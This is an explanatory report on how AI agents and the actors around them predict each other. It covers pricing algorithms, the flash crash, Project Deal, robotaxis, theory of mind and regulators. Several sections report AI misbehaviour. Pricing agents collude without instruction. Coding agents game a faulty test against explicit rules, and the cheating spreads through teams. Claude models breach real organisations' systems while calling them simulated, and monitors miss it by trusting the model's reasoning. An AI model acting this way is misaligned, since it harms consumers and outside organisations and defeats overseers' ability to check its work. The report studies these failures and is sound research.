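new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the new situation).

The learning rate α controls how fast new experience replaces old. With α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, an old value of 5, a profit of 0.3 and a best next value of 6, the entry becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. It rises because the price led to a profitable situation, even though it earned little at the time. A program can learn in this way that a costly price war is worth having.

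The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest value. They had no instruction to collude, no knowledge of the market and no means of communicating, though each could see the other's last price. Calvano and colleagues measured the result with

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms act as a single monopolist. Once the programs had settled, Δ was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85%.

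To test whether the programs had learned to punish undercutting, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. High profits alone weren't enough evidence, since the programs might have just learned badly. In these simulations, production cost 1 and the competitive price was about 1.47. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing its long-run profit by 3–4%.

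They also removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that future profits hardly counted, Δ fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a price cut, also earned little above the competitive level. Adding firms had a smaller effect, with Δ at 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on profit margins. They had no record of which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of the changes they found occurred around the time the software spread.

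Stations might adopt the software because they already expect their margins to change. To separate the effect of the software from the reasons for buying it, the researchers used adoption decisions by brands' headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. Margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

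This pattern is hard to explain if the software only predicted demand better, because a station without competitors should then have gained as well. Hammond and colleagues take their figures from a 2020 working version of the study, which found that margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in markets with two stations and 9% in all markets with competition. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would have cost drivers a little over 2 cents more a litre.

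The sources disagree about whether to call this collusion. Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest that the programs adapted in order to collude. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that adoption "may have softened competition". The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because nobody saw the programs' rules or forced a price cut to see how rivals would respond. The programs might have punished price cuts, or they might all have been poor at competing.

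Some earlier simulations found high prices even among programs with no memory, a result economists call "collusion by mistake". Better software should correct that mistake and lower prices. If programs have learned to punish price cuts, however, better software could make the punishment more reliable.

### From simulated sellers to language models

Critics of the simulations can also object that the programs take too long to learn. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years if a shop changed its price once a day, or about 19 months if it did so every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, and the researchers deliberately chose programs that learn slowly and start with no knowledge, but they accept that the time scale is an open issue. A firm could first train its program against simulated rivals,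 but real rivals might respond differently.

Language models weaken this objection because they already have a great deal of information about prices and competition before they set a price. In the study that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) takes as its starting point, Sara Fish and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would keep prices high without instructions to collude. Their agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices went. Language-model agents can also avoid competing by dividing markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by agents with memories of past rounds divided several product markets between them without communicating.

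A second objection is that the competitors in most studies are nearly identical. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion becomes harder when agents differ in patience, because the less patient one has more reason to undercut. If one of the two shops above has a δ of 0.95 and the other 0.5, the second will undercut despite the threat of three bad weeks, and the high price won't last. Real firms differ in more ways, so simulations with matched programs probably exaggerate the danger. But if rival firms all buy the same model and give it similar instructions, they become more like the simulated pairs. The paper notes that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to help set some of its domestic fares. To judge the risk in that market, a mapper needs to find out which software the other airlines use.

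### The flash crash of 2010

Pricing programs learn their responses, but programs that follow fixed rules can also reinforce one another's actions. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes before largely recovering. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), prepared by the US futures regulator (the CFTC) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the official account. The trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

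| Time (US Eastern, p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini's price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-speed trading programs trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are down to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
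| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall |

The selling program aimed to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Normally this is a cautious rule, because high volume suggests many buyers. That afternoon, the high-speed programs were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to each other, so volume rose although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's name for this, a "hot potato" effect. At 10,000 contracts a minute, the selling program would sell 900. If reselling raised the volume to 40,000, it would sell 3,600 to the same few real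 buyers.

The strength of this loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. If every contract the program sells is traded *m* times in the next minute, it adds *m* to the volume and leads the program to sell another 0.09*m*. If *m* is 5, each round of selling is 0.45 times the size of the last, so the extra selling dies away. If *m* is above about 11, each round is larger than the last. This calculation leaves out other traders and the program's limit of 75,000 contracts, but it shows how a rule that is safe in a calm market can become dangerous when other programs trade faster.

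In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-speed traders followed the same pattern during the crash as they had earlier. Together, the traders who made a living by buying and quickly reselling, fast or slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts. Kyle concludes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the high-speed traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. These traders slowed the fall at first by buying, then made it worse by selling. A supervisor who checked only whether each of their programs was behaving as usual would have had no warning of the crash.

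The five-second pause seems to have worked for the E-mini, but a similar measure failed for some individual shares. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several companies, and orders then went to other venues with fewer buyers. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54. CME runs the E-mini's market, so it has an interest in showing that its safeguard worked better. However, the official timeline also puts the start of the recovery just after the pause. Anyone planning to stop a system in an emergency should check where its traffic would go instead.

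### Project Deal: stronger and weaker agents

Agents in a market can also trade smoothly while leaving some of the people they represent worse off. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers on Slack, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval.

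Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and kept secret which one would count. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. The version that counted was one of the all-Opus ones. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard that one employee's agent bought him although he already owned the same one.

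People did better with the stronger model. In the mixed markets, those with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

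Models were assigned at random, so the model probably caused the advantage. The price comparison is slightly less certain because it covers only items that sold. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 came from its choice of buyers rather than from haggling. Anthropic sells both models and has a commercial interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth having.

People rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). An owner who sees a bicycle sell for $38 has no reason to think it could have sold for $65. But participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, and many still didn't prefer their results from Opus, the stronger model. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

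With only 28 people, the result is compatible with about 42% to 76% preferring Opus, so it doesn't show that people were indifferent. They may also have cared more about getting things they liked than about a few dollars, and all were colleagues who had volunteered. The equal fairness ratings are still a warning to anyone who relies on complaints to find out whether agents are serving people badly.

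In Project Deal, the agents reached agreements that both sides accepted, and a higher price moved money from one person to another, so it doesn't fit any of the three kinds of failure. Hammond and colleagues list "agentic inequality" separately, as an ethical problem. A map of such a market should record which model represents each person, because two people with the same goods and instructions can get different results from different models.

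### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work as a team see one another's work and can copy its faults. Vaid tested this with 20,111 agents in 17 experiments published in November 2026. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance with a program that returned the test's wrong answer.

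Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file. The file showed what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been "accepted", meaning it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Most of the rise came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that work passing the visible tests is accepted. With this sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file but not the sentence.

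Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of agents whose file contained only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a test that is easy to cheat will produce more cheats for teammates to see. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the file contained, and going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The 44% starting figure was probably higher than the earlier 4% because the agents knew how acceptance worked.

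An accepted cheat could affect other agents by showing them that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. The evidence supports both effects. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same. But even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Rejecting bad work is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

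Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. In each network, Vaid set one agent to cheat in every round and 64 to be honest, which left 191 free to do either. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

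Not all of that cheating spread from the planted agent. It had only six neighbours, so even if all of them had copied it at once, they would have made up about 3% of the free agents, and 11% cheated in the first round. Some agents seem to have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the file was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second one.

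These experiments show that one agent's cheating can cause others to cheat, but they don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an honest agent could never pass, which made cheating unusually tempting. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test. A company whose tests are sound, or whose agents do other kinds of work, could see very different rates. The differences between models may not be stable. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, the opposite of what the results for Claude Opus 5.5 might suggest.

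Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by objecting early. When the shared file didn't label the cheat, 20% of agents still cheated after a chat message named the faulty test and repeated the rule, compared with 82% when the file had already marked the cheat as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but nobody has tested this yet.

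## How an AI system predicts the actors around it

A *runtime model* is whatever an AI system uses, while operating, to predict the actors around it. For example, a coding agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted will revise its estimate of what the team allows, an estimate that no designer wrote down. The runtime model can conflict with the map of actors, which is a document that people draw up before deployment and correct afterwards. This happened when Luna described itself as the owner of Andon Labs' shop.

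A self-driving car's developer might include school districts, fire departments and vandals on a map of the actors around the car. The car's runtime model covers only what its sensors detect and what may happen over the next few seconds. The map could include a police officer directing traffic while the runtime model treats the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, and adding more actors to the map would not fix that.

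### Predict first, then plan

Traditional self-driving software first predicts where each nearby vehicle will go, then plans a route that avoids them all. Suppose such a car is trying to merge onto a busy freeway in front of a human driver, with these invented payoffs.

| | Driver slows down | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Car 3, driver −1 | Car −20, driver −20 |
| Car waits | Car 0, driver −1 | Car 0, driver 0 |

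While the car waits, drivers have no reason to slow down, so the software predicts that the next one will keep going. It treats that prediction as fixed, compares −20 for merging with 0 for waiting, and waits. The same happens with every driver after that, so the car never merges even though all the predictions are correct.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes what roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in busy enough surroundings classifies every path forward as unsafe, then stops or makes needless manoeuvres. One cause is uncertainty about where people will move. If each of 20 pedestrians has a 90% chance of staying clear of a path, and the software treats them as independent, it calculates only a 12% chance that the path will be clear.

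*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path, unless it also has a model of how people and robots make room for each other. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot until it starts to move and people make room.

Ignoring people's responses can also be unsafe. In the 2015 study's 488 test runs through dense crowds, a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre.

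### Planning on a response

A second design predicts what people will do *in response to* each plan the car might choose. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, express this as one optimisation inside another. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

c* = argmax_c R_C(x, c, h*(x, c)), where

h*(x, c) = argmax_h R_H(x, c, h).

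- x is the current state, including the positions and speeds of both vehicles.
- c is a possible plan for the car, a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, and c* is the plan it chooses.
- h is a possible sequence of actions by the human driver, and h*(x, c) is the driver's predicted response to plan c.
- R_C is the total reward the car would collect over the planning period, under an objective that its designer sets.
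- R_H is the driver's total reward, as the software estimates it.
- "argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible.

The computer has to work out the second line for every plan it considers in the first. In the merging example, it calculates that the other driver does better to slow down if the car merges (−1 rather than −20) and to keep going if the car waits. Merging is therefore worth 3 and waiting 0, so the car merges. It carries out only the first action in its plan, checks what has changed, and plans again.

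Sadigh and colleagues modelled a human driver as acting to maximise a reward, a weighted sum of features of the situation. They estimated the weights by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain examples of people's behaviour. An autonomous car using this model blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get another driver to go first, although nobody had programmed it to signal.

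Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons for using a best response instead of solving the full game between car and driver. Solving the full game takes too much computation, the game usually has several equilibria, and people don't make everyday decisions that way. In a driving simulator, the car earned significantly more reward with this method than when it treated people as obstacles. This is evidence that the model predicts people well enough to help the car, though the comparison used the car's reward rather than the driver's.

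*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) says that such actions "manipulate the user". A car rewarded for slowing someone down has a control incentive that its designer gave it on purpose. Human drivers also influence one another, for example by nudging into a lane so that others make room, but a fleet can do this to thousands of drivers a day.

### When nobody gives way

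The merging game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In one, the car merges and the other driver slows down. In the other, the car waits and the driver keeps going. The car will wait if it treats its forecast of the driver as fixed, and merge if it expects the driver to respond by slowing down. They crash if the car merges expecting the driver to slow down, while the driver keeps going expecting the car to wait.

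Let *p* be the probability that the driver doesn't slow down, perhaps because they are looking at a phone. Merging is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 3 − 23*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below about 13%. If a crash is worth −1,000 instead of −20, the limit falls to 0.3%. A planner that sets *p* to zero will merge in both cases.

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the nested method for treating the driver as a pure follower, who accepts the car's plan and never tries to change it. The method also assumes that the driver knows the plan in advance, which is realistic only over very short periods. They report that these assumptions can make the car too aggressive.

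Their alternative has two layers. A strategic layer plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of the vehicles in which the car and the human driver keep reacting to each other. A tactical layer plans the next half second in detail, using the strategic layer's results to evaluate where the car should end up. In a simulated overtaking test, the car first closed in behind the slower driver to encourage a lane change, then went around if the driver stayed in the lane. The method handled one human driver at a time, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

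Fisac and colleagues also model the driver as making mistakes, using the same kind of formula as the quantal response model of the claims game. This formula can badly underestimate mistakes caused by distraction. With the payoffs in the table, it predicts that a driver facing a merging car would fail to slow down about once in 180 million merges. A driver who hasn't seen the car isn't comparing −1 with −20, so the software needs a separate estimate of whether the driver is paying attention.

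### Inferring what a driver wants

A third design makes that estimate from the driver's behaviour. Let θ stand for something hidden about the driver, such as attention or patience, and *b*(θ) for the car's current belief about it. After seeing the driver do *h*, the car updates its belief by the rule

new *b*(θ) ∝ *b*(θ) × P(*h* | θ),

where P(*h* | θ) is the probability that a driver of type θ would act that way, and ∝ means "proportional to".

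Suppose 80% of drivers are accommodating and always let a merging car in, while the other 20% never do. If merging is worth 3 when the driver lets the car in and −20 when the driver doesn't, merging at once is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 = −1.6 on average. Waiting is worth 0, so the car should wait rather than merge at once. But it could first edge towards the lane and see how the driver responds. Suppose accommodating drivers ease off 90% of the time when they see this, and the others 20% of the time. A driver who eases off is then accommodating with probability 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 95%, and merging is worth about 1.8. A driver who doesn't ease off is probably not accommodating, so the car stays where it is. If edging forward is safe and has no penalty, testing the driver first is worth about 1.4 on average.

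*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that rewards a car for reducing its uncertainty about a human driver as well as for making progress. The car learned to inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go through. This worked significantly better than watching the driver passively.

Even a crude model of a person can help if the system keeps updating its plan as the person acts. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people each worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of targets. The robot assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, but people often didn't. When it replanned after each of the person's moves, the team finished significantly faster than when it stuck to its original plan. Other tasks, such as merging a car at speed, leave less time to recover from a wrong prediction.

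### What people have learned about robotaxis

Drivers also form beliefs about the car, and they learn to take advantage of one that nearly always gives way. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver, Rojas, who goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because "I know that automatic car is gonna stop". This makes her the leader and the car the follower. In the merging game, a driver who goes ahead gets 0 if the car waits and −20 if it doesn't, so going ahead is better than slowing down if the car waits more than 95% of the time.

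Waymo made its self-driving cars less passive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, says the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". He says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One passenger had avoided taking them downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now finds them as good as an Uber.

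Pedestrians noticed as well. A man on a crosswalk was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he was out of its way, and he guessed correctly that the company had changed its software. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, but that figure doesn't separate the newer driving style from the older one. The evidence that people adapted to the cars is anecdotal, so nobody can say how common Rojas's habit is or whether the assertive software has reduced it.

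The merging table doesn't describe vandals, because they gain from damage that ordinary drivers try to avoid. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several Waymo cars, and the company suspended its service downtown. A reward function learned from ordinary driving gives the car no basis for predicting an attack, so the operator has to decide when to keep cars away from a crowd.

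A passenger's condition can be hard to judge too, because a sleeping passenger may look much like an unconscious one to someone checking on the car. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

### Emergency crews and school buses

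Emergencies are harder for the cars because the people involved deliberately override the usual rules. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the cars have driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the regulator's head, Jonathan Morrison, rejects the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

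Waymo's repairs show how difficult it is to correct a runtime model one situation at a time:

- *School buses.* Some cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said it had made updates to fix the problem.
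- *Construction zones.* A recall report from NHTSA (2026) says that in June Waymo began installing software that recognises freeway construction zones better and improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.
- *Closed lanes and police signals.* In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

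Before the November recall, a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Software that predicts only the police cars' speed will treat them as slow vehicles to overtake, so it has to infer what the officers are trying to do. California had already banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 service areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

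Emergency crews also have to adjust to Waymo's cars. GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, describes an online course from Waymo that teaches crews how to deal with them. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxi* that the company has also built a virtual human driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents.

### How a language model works out who is writing

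A language-model agent usually cannot see the person it is dealing with, so it infers their role, knowledge and aims from the wording of their messages, the deployer's instructions, any stored notes and whatever its tools return. It can do this because training a model to predict text also teaches it to use clues about the writer. A nurse and a ten-year-old, for example, continue the same sentence differently. The agent generally does not keep an explicit list of probabilities like the car's.

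The update rule still shows how strong a clue is. Suppose one message in 100 comes from a shop's owner, who mentions being the owner half the time, and 1% of other messages falsely claim the same. A message with the claim then has about a 34% chance of coming from the owner. If customers learn that the claim gets them discounts, and the share of other messages that make it rises to 5%, the chance falls to about 9%. An agent still using the old rate would estimate 34%. A login that only the owner can use would be better evidence than any wording.

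Predicting people also requires keeping track of what they know. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others *theory of mind*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names the false-belief test as one of the most widely used ways to study it. In one such test, Ana puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a coat pocket. Someone who predicts that Ana will look in the drawer has distinguished where she believes the keys are from where they actually are.

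Language models now pass such tests, but a score can overstate or understate their ability to reason about beliefs. A model that can reason about beliefs may still fail because it misread the story or lost track of the keys. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separated these errors from belief reasoning by having a formal planning program do the reading and keep a verified record of where everything was. With that help, GPT-4o came close to human performance on two benchmarks, so those benchmarks may mainly test reading and keeping track of where things are.

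Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside a model, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open one, to see how it gets the right answer. One group of its components detects when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a later group retrieves the answer. The same pattern appeared when the story was about an out-of-date photograph instead of a person's belief, so the mechanism seems to be a general one for spotting mismatches. That is enough to answer the question about Ana's keys, but it is little evidence that the model can work out why Ben moved them or whether he will lie about it.

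Newer tests are closer to what agents do at work. *EnactToM* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that act in a physical or simulated space. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan actions that give someone else a particular belief. An agent that can plan such actions could explain things better and also deceive more effectively.

### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

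An agent can also be wrong about its surroundings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment gave it to them. Nobody had identified the companies they reached as actors in the test.

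Trusting the instructions was reasonable at first. Suppose a model starts 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its confidence that it is in a simulation should fall to about 31% after seven signs and below 2% after ten. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 saw considerable evidence that its surroundings were real but kept describing them as simulated.

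In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which relied on what the models said they believed. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, meaning the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

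Two tests support the new account of Mythos 5. In the first, Anthropic showed individual outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the model, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies hadn't seen the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. The stronger test reran the model from points within the incident, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A better estimate of its surroundings would therefore not have been enough, because the model gave too little weight to the harm it could cause if its main assumption was wrong.

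Other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its error, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed.

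In a simulated version of one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was correct in this case. The lower rate is encouraging, but it can't show what they would do on the real internet.

An AI system's mistaken account of its surroundings can also mislead whoever is checking the system. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Such monitors need to see the evidence directly and assess it separately from the model's explanation.

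## Institutions that respond to an AI system

Regulators, police forces and legislatures also respond to AI systems, usually more slowly than drivers or programmers do. They are harder to predict than a single person because other people set the limits of what they may do, they often learn about a system only from the company that runs it, and their members may disagree about how to respond.

### Modelling an institution

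A mapper should record an institution's mandate (what it exists to do), what it can observe, its powers, its delay in responding and its internal disagreements. The first four differ widely among three institutions that had to deal with AI agents' actions in 2026.

| | European Commission's AI Office | White House AI task force | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Enforce EU rules for AI developers | Protect federal systems and carry out an accord with AI companies | Investigate crimes in the city |
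| What it can observe | Documents and answers it requests from companies | Mostly what companies tell it | Whatever arrives through its tip form |
| Powers | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales | Public demands, with no stated penalties | Vet tips and decide which to follow up |
| Delay in 2026 | More than two months before its questions became public | A public statement on the day of a disclosure | More than 11 weeks before it knew that anything had happened |

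Disagreements within an institution can decide what it does, though they are harder to put in a table. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an AI policy because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed a similar order less than two weeks later, according to Newsday. The order asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days. A mapper who assumed that the White House had a single, settled view would have struggled to predict the signing date or the 30-day period.

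The leaders of the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, come from agencies with different mandates. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and the vice chairs include a Pentagon official and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. One leader could see an incident as a security breach while another sees it as a broken promise to consumers.

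### Rules that arrive too late

Suppose a developer releases a new version of an agent every four months, and a regulator takes ten months to turn a complaint into a rule.

| Month | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases version 1, which sometimes submits false information through web forms | |
| 2 | | Receives a complaint about the forms |
| 4 | Releases version 2, which asks before submitting a form | Requests documents about version 1 |
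| 8 | Releases version 3, which skips forms and connects directly to other organisations' software | Drafts a rule that a person must approve every form |
| 12 | Releases version 4 | The rule takes effect |

By month 12, the rule restricts something the agent no longer does and doesn't cover the new way it can send false information. A rule against giving public bodies false information by any route would stay relevant longer, though inspectors would find it harder to check. Penalties for past conduct also stay relevant, because a later version doesn't change what the earlier one did.

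Delay can also make an institution overcorrect. Let *g* be the gap between how strict the rules need to be and how strict they are. Each quarter, the regulator closes a fraction *k* of the gap it measured one quarter earlier, so

*g*(*t*+1) = *g*(*t*) − *k* *g*(*t*−1).

If the rules start out 10 points too lax and *k* is 1, the gap runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and repeats forever. Each time the rules reach the right level, the regulator is still acting on an old measurement and pushes them past it, first making them too strict and later too lax. With *k* = 0.5, the gap shrinks toward zero, running 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0. The gap shrinks only if *k* is below 1, or below about 0.62 when the delay is two quarters. A regulator with old information must therefore either correct gently, which leaves a real danger in place for longer, or find a faster source of information.

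### From break-ins to auditors

The official reactions to the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents entered outside organisations' systems during tests, took months to develop.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic begins a company-wide security effort and freezes changes to its training environments for about a month |
| June | Trump signs the order on early access to models |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models |
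| July 30 | Anthropic reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems |
| August 2 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes changes to its testing |
| September 29 | AI companies sign an accord with the White House |
| October 9 | Anthropic discloses more incidents, and the task force declares incident reporting "not optional" |
| October 14 | Euronews reports that the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
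| December 3 | Six companies agree to hire outside auditors by December 31 |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

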